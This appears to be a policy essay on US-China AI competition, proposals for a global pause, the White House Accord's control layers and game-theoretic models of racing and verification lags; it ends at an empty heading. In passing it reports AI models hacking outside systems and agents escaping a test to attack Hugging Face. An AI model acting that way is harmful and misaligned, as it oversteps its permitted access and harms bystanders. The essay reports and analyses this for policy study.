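According to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, Amodei would support a full pause if it were global and verifiable and included China, but he warns against delay by the United States alone. Until such an agreement exists, he wants to keep restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and asks Congress to pass three bills that would tighten them.

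These controls matter to his plan because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A slowdown of a year or two would use up that lead unless China also slowed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that an American slowdown would hold China back somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to steal or to "distil", which means training their own models on another model's outputs. But it would not slow the progress Chinese researchers make independently.

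The controls also make an agreement less attractive to China. If both countries slowed down while China was short of chips, China would remain behind, and its leaders could see the offer as an attempt to make the American lead permanent. Leicht and Singer argue that Beijing dismissed Amodei's proposal partly because it feared such containment. Amodei's defence of the controls is strongest if China refuses to slow down, since democracies would then need all the time they could get. If China is willing to negotiate, the United States would probably have to say which controls it would relax in return for verified restraint. Pausing first, as Lifland proposes, would show Beijing that Washington was serious, but the United States would give up some of the lead that Amodei wants to protect.

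## Why Washington and Beijing have resisted a slowdown

An international slowdown would need the consent of the American and Chinese governments, and in 2026 both spoke against the idea. American officials argued that slowing down would let China take the lead. Chinese officials and experts saw the proposal as a plan to stop China from catching up. The two governments have still begun to talk about AI accidents and have reached a few agreements, but none of these limits how fast anyone develops AI.

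### The American case

On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei's first essay, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its competitive edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). President Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

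Much of the case against a slowdown concerns security. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. On this view, a slowdown would leave the danger from powerful AI in place, and American banks, hospitals and armed forces would have to defend themselves against stronger systems than their own. The economic stakes also look enormous to Trump, who says AI will eclipse the Industrial Revolution.

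These are good reasons for the United States not to stop alone, but much weaker reasons to reject a slowdown that inspectors could verify in both countries, because the officials all assume in their statements that China would keep developing AI. A lead over China also gives little protection against accidents with American models, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

The administration says companies will prevent such accidents. Jensen Huang, then the chief executive of Nvidia, said at the White House in September that "safety is how trust is earned", which suggests that customers will punish careless developers. Some of Trump's advisers also distrust government oversight. According to the blog analysis *artificial intelligence policy* (2026), the investor David Sacks warned Trump in May that even voluntary government reviews of new models could "harden into de facto licensing", which a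 later administration might abuse.

But accidents can also harm parties other than a company's customers. Hugging Face, for example, was a bystander to OpenAI's test. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Self-regulation works only if executives act on such warnings, and they have less reason to do so when a delay would help their rivals. Bessent's position is somewhat stricter than Johnson's, since he has said that AI companies should be held accountable for what they create.

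### The Chinese case

Beijing responded to Amodei's essay within two days. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, was milder, saying that all parties should promote open and inclusive AI development and that fear-mongering and confrontation would only make good global governance harder.

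The main Chinese objection is to combining restraint with chip controls, as Amodei asked for in his essay. Xiang Ligang, a commentator on technology policy, pointed out that Amodei accepts that China's cooperation is needed while openly trying to widen the American lead. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, told the *Global Times* that a country naturally wants everyone to slow down once staying ahead becomes difficult. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, which gives it a commercial interest in restraining them.

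American statements give this argument some support. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was the most advanced that China could buy under licence, and that China's own chipmakers were probably many years behind. Chinese models have come close to American ones on many benchmarks. An equal slowdown under these export controls would preserve the American lead just as China was narrowing it.

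Under a fixed ceiling, such as the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft, new training in both countries would eventually reach the same level, and the United States would lose most of its advantage. Chinese leaders would therefore have less reason to object to a ceiling than to a speed limit, and American leaders would have more, so the two governments can be expected to prefer different kinds of limit.

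The Chinese case has weaknesses too. Chinese experts described the companies' call to slow down and the government's refusal as two forms of the same policy, but the Trump administration has rejected Amodei's plan. Stan notes that the commerce ministry treated an executive's personal essay as White House policy. Ma also predicted that no company would slow down, but Anthropic has since postponed a training run, though only by about six weeks. The *Global Times* belongs to the Communist Party's newspaper group, so the experts it chooses to quote are better evidence of the official line than of the range of Chinese opinion.

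Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Chinese leaders do not deny that AI is dangerous. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua's account of the two presidents' November meeting, Xi Jinping calls on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. Beijing's public objections are mostly to the motives behind a slowdown and the terms on offer.

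### Making the race safer without slowing it

Some researchers accept that neither government will slow down, so they look for cooperation that does not require it. In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue that the United States can benefit from working with China on safety without trusting it or sharing its best models. Their main example is an AI agent that causes a cyber incident. The damage could spread to uninvolved countries through shared software and supply chains, so both governments would want an early warning.

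Under this approach, governments could report serious incidents to each other, keep a hotline open for emergencies, and exchange methods for testing models before release. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and attacked Chinese computers, Beijing could mistake the accident for a deliberate attack. A hotline might prevent that by letting Washington explain quickly what had happened.

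Even this modest cooperation puts whoever goes first at a disadvantage. Zhang and Du note that reporting a failure makes everyone safer, but the party that reports it takes the blame and may reveal weaknesses to attackers. A government could therefore join a reporting scheme and then report very little.

Incident reports and hotlines are also used mainly after something has gone wrong. They do not address the fear that models are improving faster than researchers can learn to control them, which is why MIRI and Amodei want more time. Still, MIRI's gradual path to a treaty begins with similar contacts between officials, and governments that had compared test results would find it easier to negotiate limits later.

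### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the summit with making the two countries' approach to AI more pragmatic. DigiChina's collection of specialist commentary, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, describes the promise of the summit's new channels for dialogue as uncertain.

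During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms both measures but uses the term "artificial intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the governments also planned a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces.

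Neither measure limits the speed of development. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down. Trump said at the time of the visit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The channel also lacks some basic rules. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Without a definition of a serious incident, either government could stay silent about an embarrassing one and still claim to have kept its word.

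The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. The exchange would show each government something about how the other recognises a dangerous model. But governments can share testing methods without sharing results, and neither has promised to hold back a model that fails.

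Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This would restrict how armed forces use AI, but not how quickly companies or armies develop it. Xinhua's account contains only Xi's general remark about human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails", but neither Bessent nor Xinhua describes any.

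The United States and China kept competing over AI around the time of the meeting. Three days before it, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and they have yet to settle tariffs.

### The White House Accord

Washington's main response to the accidents at American companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

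- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers.

The Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its one-page text allows for the measures to become law later. Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei, who also signed, called the Accord only "a start".

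On 3 December the administration and the companies set the first deadlines for four central goals of a "nonbinding" agreement, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce its internal controls, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

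The Accord does not limit the speed of development. An auditor's findings might delay a model while its developer fixed a fault, but the agreement gives neither the auditor nor the government the power to stop a training run. The companies also hire the auditors, which raises the concerns about independence that Karpf has about embedded evaluators. Thorough audits could give a future regulator useful experience and records, but it is uncertain whether there will be one. In October the White House created a task force to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, and Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) indicates that its job includes preventing excessive rules.

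### What could change either position

Evidence of danger in American models has already changed American policy a little. The Trump administration revoked its predecessor's executive order on AI on its first day and has usually opposed rules that might slow innovation. But on 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that set up voluntary government access to certain advanced models before release. According to a legal analysis published by Mondaq, new frontier models prompted the shift, and the order is meant to strengthen national cybersecurity. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* recounts that, within days of the order, worries about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's latest models led to government action on exports.

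The history of that order also shows how strong the resistance is. *Oversight by Invitation* (Loring, Lee et al., 2026) recounts that Trump phoned to cancel the signing of an earlier version in May, hours before the ceremony. He said that the United States was leading China and added, "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way". He signed a lighter version two weeks later.

The summer's accidents led to the Accord. Basu calls them the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, but the government responded with company audits and did not limit the pace of development. At the December meeting, officials and companies also discussed AI companies' recent discoveries affecting the security of cryptography. They repeated the government's view that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", and the new deadlines applied only to the Accord's controls.

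A much worse accident could have a larger effect, as MIRI expects, since political will can appear suddenly. But the events of 2026 are only weak evidence that it would lead to a slowdown. Each time, officials found a way to improve their information or security without giving up any of the American lead, and they could probably do the same after a more serious incident. If a Chinese model were responsible, American officials would probably treat the accident as another reason to stay ahead, as Bessent already does with cyberattacks.

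There is less evidence about Beijing. An accident with a Chinese model would test Xi's insistence on human control and might lead the government to restrict its own companies. But China would still object to chip controls, so it could tighten its domestic rules and still refuse an international slowdown. Evidence from one country's laboratories would also have to reach the other government and convince it. Neither government has said publicly which incidents it would report.

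## When restraint pays better than racing

American officials mostly argue against stopping while China races ahead. That leaves open what either country would do if it knew the other had stopped. If each would then stop too, an agreement would need only reliable inspection, but otherwise it would also need penalties. Game theorists have built several models of the AI race to study this question.

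### Two games with different stable outcomes

Solving most of these models means finding a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Such an outcome is stable, but not necessarily good for anyone.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each suspect does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so mutual betrayal is the only equilibrium, even though both would do better if both stayed silent. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) traces the game to two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation in 1950.

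In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who trusts the other to stay has no reason to leave, and one who doesn't should go after rabbits. The game therefore has two equilibria, and both hunters prefer the one where they catch the stag. An essay in Fortune (2026) argues that competition between the United States and China over AI resembles a stag hunt, because cooperation could prevent dangerous mistakes that hurt both countries.

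Formal work on the subject began with *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which competing teams can neglect safety to build AI sooner. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model showed how competition can reduce safety, and how disaster can become more likely when teams know too much about each other's progress. But the model assumed that the harm from a catastrophe could not exceed the value of winning, and much of the later disagreement is about how large that harm is.

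### A race with numbers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) uses a game simple enough to solve by hand. Two companies compete for a prize of 100 points over an average of nine rounds. In each round, a company can develop safely and advance one step, or develop unsafely and advance one and a half. The company that advances furthest wins the prize, and they split it if they tie. Unsafe rounds also earn more points immediately, but an unsafe winner may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of this setback is p for a company that is unsafe in every round.

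Suppose each company chooses one approach and keeps to it. Two safe companies tie, so each receives half the prize and one point a round, or 59 in total. A safe company with an unsafe rival loses the prize and earns 0.6 a round, or 5.4. Its rival earns 2.4 a round and wins the prize, which makes 121.6 if there is no setback. Two unsafe companies tie and earn 2 a round, which makes 68 each before the risk. The expected payoffs to a company are therefore:

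| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company is safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Company is unsafe | (1 − p) × 121.6 | (1 − p) × 68 |

Mutual safety is an equilibrium if neither company would gain by becoming unsafe:

59 ≥ (1 − p) × 121.6, so p ≥ 1 − 59/121.6 ≈ 0.515.

Mutual racing is an equilibrium if neither would gain by becoming safe:

(1 − p) × 68 ≥ 5.4, so p ≤ 1 − 5.4/68 ≈ 0.921.

Below 0.515, only racing is stable. Between 0.515 and 0.921, racing and safety are both stable, as in a stag hunt. Above 0.921, only safety is stable.

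The game is a prisoner's dilemma when p is between about 0.13 and 0.515. In that range, both companies would gain from mutual safety, but each would cheat unless something removed the advantage of cheating. Below about 0.13, each company expects a higher payoff if both race than if both are safe, so neither has a reason to want an agreement. Game theorists call this case "Deadlock".

A company that can change its approach between rounds can cheat more effectively by being unsafe once and safe from then on, which beats an always-safe rival by half a step. In a nine-round game with p at 0.9, the single unsafe round carries only a 10% risk of a setback and raises the expected payoff from 59 to about 99. Always playing safe is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the risk levels that Fernández Domingos and Han tested. When p is 0.9, the only equilibrium among the strategies they considered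 is for both companies to start safe and then copy each other's previous move. Restraint can last in this game if each company notices cheating in time and responds to it.

### How people played it

The researchers also had people play the game online in anonymous pairs for a £2 prize, and 340 completed the experiment. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that participants would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants chose the unsafe option about 56% of the time at both levels, compared with 64% at 10%.

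Participants seemed to respond more to their rivals. In the main analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were roughly twice as high after the rival had just made one, though a second analysis found a smaller effect. When both players had been safe in the previous round, those who were behind were more likely to turn unsafe than those who were ahead. This last result is fragile because it was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for each participant's first move. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as proof of cause and effect.

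If governments behaved in the same way, a country that fell behind would take more risks, and a rival's efforts to hold it back could make the race more dangerous. But the behaviour of strangers playing for a few pounds is weak evidence of how governments would act, since governments have advisers, intelligence services and much more to lose.

### Disasters that would hit both sides

In the experiment a setback hurts only the winner, whereas an AI system that escaped human control could harm everyone. If a setback, which has probability p, wiped out both companies' earnings, a safe company facing an unsafe rival would expect (1 − p) × 5.4. It could expect (1 − p) × 68 by racing too, so racing is the best reply to a racing rival unless a setback is certain. Mutual safety is still stable when p is above 0.515, because a company that raced alone would risk its own earnings too.

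*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper, draws a bleaker conclusion from similar reasoning. It describes a "suicide region" in which countries deploy a technology that they know may destroy them. A country that holds its fire in a nuclear standoff preserves the peace, but a country that waits in the paper's AI race does nothing to reduce the chance of catastrophe, so the harm a catastrophe would do doesn't affect its decision. A Lowy Institute commentary similarly argues that both countries share the danger but only the winner gets the prize.

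This is true of a country whose rival will go ahead regardless. If the rival would also wait, waiting reduces the danger, and how bad a catastrophe would be matters again to the country's decision. The paper helps explain how two countries could become trapped in a race, but it doesn't show that they would abandon an agreement they both trusted.

Abraham and colleagues give a simple condition for telling the two cases apart. Suppose the first country to develop AI that can do most human work gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. A country that stays cautious while its rival accelerates still wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay an expected cost of c. Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma if

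(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

Mutual caution is also stable if c, the expected loss from accelerating, is larger than the gain on the left-hand side. For example, if coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 40 and x is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 60 = 12, so c must be above 12. For a country that considered second place worthless, c would have to be above 20.

How likely a catastrophe must be depends on how bad it would be. Hunter Ash, an opponent of AI safety campaigns, argues that fear of disaster can't restrain anyone unless its probability is "well north of 50%". *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, replies that the 50% figure assumes disaster is only as bad as victory is good. Let q be the probability of disaster and suppose that disaster is k times as bad as winning is good. If a win is worth 1 and nothing changes when nobody builds, building alone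 is worth

(1 − q) − q × k,

which is negative once q is above 1/(1 + k). If disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk makes mutual restraint stable. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1% risk is enough. The experiment's threshold is close to one half because a setback there can take away only what the company has earned.

Some leaders might value winning very highly. A commenter on the post notes that fast progress could decide whether people alive today die of ageing. A leader who believed this would accept more risk.

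*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It assumes that each country wants to maximise its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone always loses. But the formula has no term for catastrophe, so the dilemma follows directly from that assumption. The formula could still accurately describe a government that sees defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and loss of control as a distant one.

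### A moratorium between unequal rivals

Roussel and colleagues ask when self-interest would lead two unequal countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. One country leads, the other lags, and each chooses to pause or race. Their model uses these quantities:

- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability, which is zero if the countries are level.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and a country whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W.
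- C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence compared with the value of a safe win. It can be greater than 1.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The larger it is, the less a lead in capability decides who wins.
- s is the level of safety, which is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. A racing country that wins therefore has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.
- B is the boost from racing while the other country pauses, equal to (1 − s)/σ.

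If both countries make the same choice, the leader loses with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(Δ/σ)). The leader will keep to a pause that its rival is also keeping if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1.

A larger advantage for the winner makes cheating more attractive, so a cheater must stand to lose more to be deterred. A larger lead makes cheating less attractive to the leader, who would probably win anyway and gains little by taking risks. The laggard's condition is the same except that 1 − P replaces P, so a larger lead makes the laggard more tempted to cheat.

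In one of the paper's cases, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. The formulas then give these minimum values of C:

| Gap (Δ) | Leader's chance of winning if both pause | Leader keeps the pause if C is at least | Laggard keeps the pause if C is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 0 | 3.6 |

A moratorium lasts only if both countries keep it, so its stability depends on whether the lagging country is willing to. If C is above about 4.2, the lagging country will keep the moratorium however far behind it is. For evenly matched rivals, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 halves the minimum C needed, from 1.6 to 0.8.

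Roussel and colleagues write that the temptation to race peaks when countries are neck and neck. Their formulas support this for the leader, but the cost needed to make a mutual pause stable is lowest when the countries are level. An essay in Lawfare similarly argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the competition is. This complicates Amodei's plan to keep chip controls until China agrees to slow down, because a wider American lead would make China less willing to keep an agreement. Even level rivals could fail to reach the pause they both prefer, because mutual racing also remains stable between them until C reaches about 8.9.

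The model assumes that a pause removes the danger entirely. If researchers learned little during it, the danger would remain and restraint would bring less benefit. The 15% figure is a rough estimate from surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. Two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a moratorium and helped fund the race experiment.

Governments may be able to change the winner's advantage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) suggest that the United States could make other countries less likely to attack it first by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten them. If China believed that assurance, it would also have less to fear from coming second, which would make a mutual pause easier to keep.

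Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that once the number of competing firms passes a critical level, each keeps racing even though it expects reaching human-level AI to leave it worse off. Two governments that agreed to slow down would therefore have to restrain their own companies.

### When states disagree about the risk

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier AI development. Their argument needs both claims because, as Wagman (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, restraint is rational only if each side is confident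 that the other is also constrained.

The main difficulty is that each government acts on its own estimate of the danger, and Trump has sounded less worried than Xi. Suppose, for illustration, that the two countries were playing the experiment's game and Washington put the risk of a setback at 30% and Beijing at 60%. Beijing would expect 59 from mutual safety and about 49 from racing alone, so it would keep an agreement it trusted. Washington would expect about 85 from racing alone, so it would cheat. Beijing could foresee this and would race too, because it would expect 27 if both raced and only 5.4 if Washington raced alone.

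Yet Washington would also prefer mutual safety, worth 59 points, to mutual racing, worth about 48. Both countries could therefore gain from an agreement despite their disagreement, but it would have to lower Washington's payoff from cheating by at least 26 points. In this example, Martin and Kelly's conclusion would hold only if Washington expected to face such a penalty for cheating.

Abraham and colleagues likewise think countries can cooperate only if they agree that the risks outweigh the advantage of coming first, and if each can show the other that it is keeping its commitments. Public statements would not be enough, since a government could exaggerate its fears to persuade its rival to slow down.

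A country can also punish a cheating rival by going back to racing. Abraham and colleagues show, in a many-round version of their model, that this threat can sustain cooperation if countries gain more from mutual caution than from mutual racing in the rounds before anyone develops the technology. But the game ends once someone develops it, so the threat works best while both countries expect that to be far off. If both thought it was months away, neither would have much future cooperation to lose, and the agreement would need another penalty.

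### Evidence that would settle the question

Officials' statements so far give little evidence of whether their governments are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Racing is the best reply to a racing rival in both games, so Johnson's warning about losing the country's edge to China fits either. Each government's response to an offer of a short pause, with reliable inspection and no lasting advantage for either side, would be better evidence. A government that refused even though it trusted the inspectors would probably prefer to race while its rival paused, but a refusal would be much harder to interpret if the government distrusted them.

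Researchers could also narrow the disagreement about payoffs. The case for restraint would be stronger if they showed that extra months of safety work make new models reliably easier to control, because that would mean a slowdown removes some of the danger. The value of winning depends partly on how long a lead lasts. If followers keep catching up within 6 to 12 months and the leader can't turn its advantage into lasting military power in that time, coming second is much less harmful than many officials fear.

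Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly recognise the cost of losing control. They cite open letters, opinion polls, new safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Letters and polls are only indirect evidence of what governments think, and Trump has since revoked Biden's order.

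## How quickly cheating must be detected

Two countries that distrust each other can still keep an agreement if each expects to discover cheating early enough. Suppose one of them secretly resumes training and the other finds out a week later. The other resumes too, and the cheater has given up a safe arrangement for a dangerous race in which it is one week ahead. If discovery takes a year, the cheater may have a lead that its rival cannot close. A government that foresees this has a reason to cheat first or not to sign.

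The detection lag is the time between when a violation starts and when the other parties discover it. How short it must be depends on how valuable a head start is, how dangerous a race would be, and how fast the cheater can advance.

### What the first to cheat can gain

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give a simple condition for an agreement to be stable. They have in mind agreements that governments would check or enforce through devices built into AI chips, but the condition applies more widely. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of two countries. If one cheats, the other abandons the agreement on finding out, and they race. Let V be the value of winning the race safely, d the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and p the probability that the first to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. Defeat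 and catastrophe are both worth 0. Cheating does not pay if

V × (1 − d) × p < 1.

The detection lag affects p. If equal rivals discover cheating almost at once, p stays close to 0.5, and it rises as the cheater gets more time alone. With V at 1.5 and d at 10%, the agreement is stable as long as p is below 0.74, so a cheater would need odds of about three to one. If V is 2, the limit falls to 0.56, and a small head start could be enough to break the agreement. Once d exceeds 1 − 1/V, which is one third when V is 1.5, cheating does not pay even if it guarantees victory. (The paper gives this threshold as 1/V, but that follows from its inequality only when V is 2.)

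Aarne and Petrie conclude that the most stable agreement is the one that gives the first defector the smallest increase in its chance of winning. By that standard, chips that only report what they have been doing are better than chips that block forbidden training, although blocking may look safer. If one country secretly learned to bypass the block, its rival's chips would stay restricted while the cheater built up a lead. With reporting alone, the rival can resume training as soon as it sees a violation.

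They therefore expect agreements based on verification to be more stable, unless a violation lasting only hours could win the race or cause a catastrophe, which they consider implausible for now. But such an agreement could collapse suddenly, with both countries using large stocks of unrestricted chips for the methods they had banned. The condition also makes cheating look somewhat less attractive than it probably is, because most governments would prefer defeat by a rival to destruction by an AI.

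### The longest lag that pacing can survive

Aarne and Petrie do not calculate how p depends on the lag. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, build the lag into a model of two companies and work out when pacing can last. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

Each company chooses a development speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is also between 0 and 1. Companies that pace advance at speed g and stay within what safety research can handle, so they face no risk. Companies that race advance at speed 1. Once the leader gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can happen that permanently ends both companies' profits. The other quantities are:

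- α is the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability.
- β is the rate at which its profit falls as its rival's capability grows. It is smaller than α.
- r is the discount rate, which measures how much the companies prefer early profits to later ones. It is larger than α − β.
- λ is the effective hazard. The actual risk of disaster may grow as the leader gets further ahead of safety research, and λ is the constant risk per unit of time that would make racing worth the same.
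- λmax is the highest level that the actual risk can reach.
- L is the lag before a company sees what its rival has developed. A new model stays hidden inside the company for this long and then goes into use.

Suppose each company paces as long as everything it has seen of its rival is consistent with pacing, and otherwise races forever. A cheater can then race unseen for a time L and gain a lead of L × (1 − g). It keeps that lead, because afterwards both companies race at the same speed. Let B(L) be the cheater's payoff, which rises with L, and let P = 1/[r − g(α − β)] be the payoff from pacing forever. The lag at which the two are equal is L*. Proposition 4 of the paper distinguishes three cases:

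- If λ < (1 − g)(α − β), pacing cannot last at any lag. The right-hand side is the extra profit growth that companies get when both race instead of pacing. With a hazard this low, both prefer the race, so catching a cheater at once would not help.
- If λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β) and λmax < (1 − g)α, pacing can last only if L is no longer than L*. Here (1 − g)α is the extra profit growth of a company that races while its rival keeps pacing.
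- If λ ≥ (1 − g)α, pacing can last at any lag. Racing is so dangerous that it does not pay even against a rival that never finds out.

The proposition leaves open the case where λ is below (1 − g)α but λmax is not. This case cannot arise when the hazard is constant, because λ and λmax are then equal.

A numerical example shows how much the danger matters. Let α be 0.40, β 0.32 and r 0.10 a year, let safety research advance at half of full speed, and let the hazard be constant. Pacing is then worth P = 1/(0.10 − 0.5 × 0.08) ≈ 16.7, and the cheater's payoff simplifies to

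B(L) = 1/a − e^(−aL) × (1/a − 1/b), where a = r − α + gβ + λ and b = r − α + β + λ.

Setting B(L) equal to P gives the longest lag:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.04 | None |
| 0.05 | About 1 year |
| 0.10 | About 5.6 years |
| 0.20 or more | Any lag |

Doubling the hazard from 0.05 to 0.10 makes the permissible lag in detecting cheating more than five times as long. Companies that see little danger therefore need much faster monitoring to keep an agreement than companies that see a lot. People who disagree about the risk will also disagree about how intrusive inspections have to be.

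Both companies racing remains an equilibrium no matter how long cheating takes to detect or how great the danger is, because a company that slows down while its rival races loses profit without reducing the risk. Fast detection can keep two companies from speeding up again, but they still have to find a way to slow down together first.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by revealing a company's internal progress before release. To do so, the evaluators would have to tell the company's rivals promptly. METR's risk assessments of Anthropic would do little to shorten the lag if they appeared months after the work they described. The attack on Hugging Face also showed that hidden AI models can cause danger before they go into use. Fudenberg and Koh assume otherwise in their model, so they understate the value of such access.

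### Learning that a rival has stopped

A country or company also needs to know that its rival has complied. Anthropic's conditions for a meaningful pause, quoted by Lawfare, include each developer verifying "that the others have actually stopped". Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model this problem, assuming that stopping is permanent and that the danger ends once both companies have stopped. If companies learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, one that stops alone falls behind and still faces the danger from its rival's work, so both may race until a disaster happens.

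In the constant-risk version of the model, racing forever can sustain itself if the average delay is longer than (λ − α + β)/(rα), where λ is now the hazard while anyone is still developing. With the paper's figures (r = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and λ = 1), the limit is 15 years if the rates are annual. The limit is this long because a hazard of 1 means a 63% chance of disaster within a year. If the average delay is shorter than the limit, both companies eventually stop, although each would like the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh find that this waiting makes development go too far by an amount roughly proportional to the average delay.

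A modest improvement in monitoring could make an agreement harder to keep if each company strongly suspects that its rival will never stop. Faster detection helps a company that stops first, because a willing rival follows sooner. But it also means a company loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, which can ruin a plan for both to stop on an agreed date. With the same figures, if each company sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop, stopping on an agreed date works while the average detection delay is longer than about 2.3 years. Below that, each company prefers to wait for proof. Cooperation becomes possible again only when the delay falls below about seven months, at which point stopping first becomes worthwhile.

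### How much monitoring is enough

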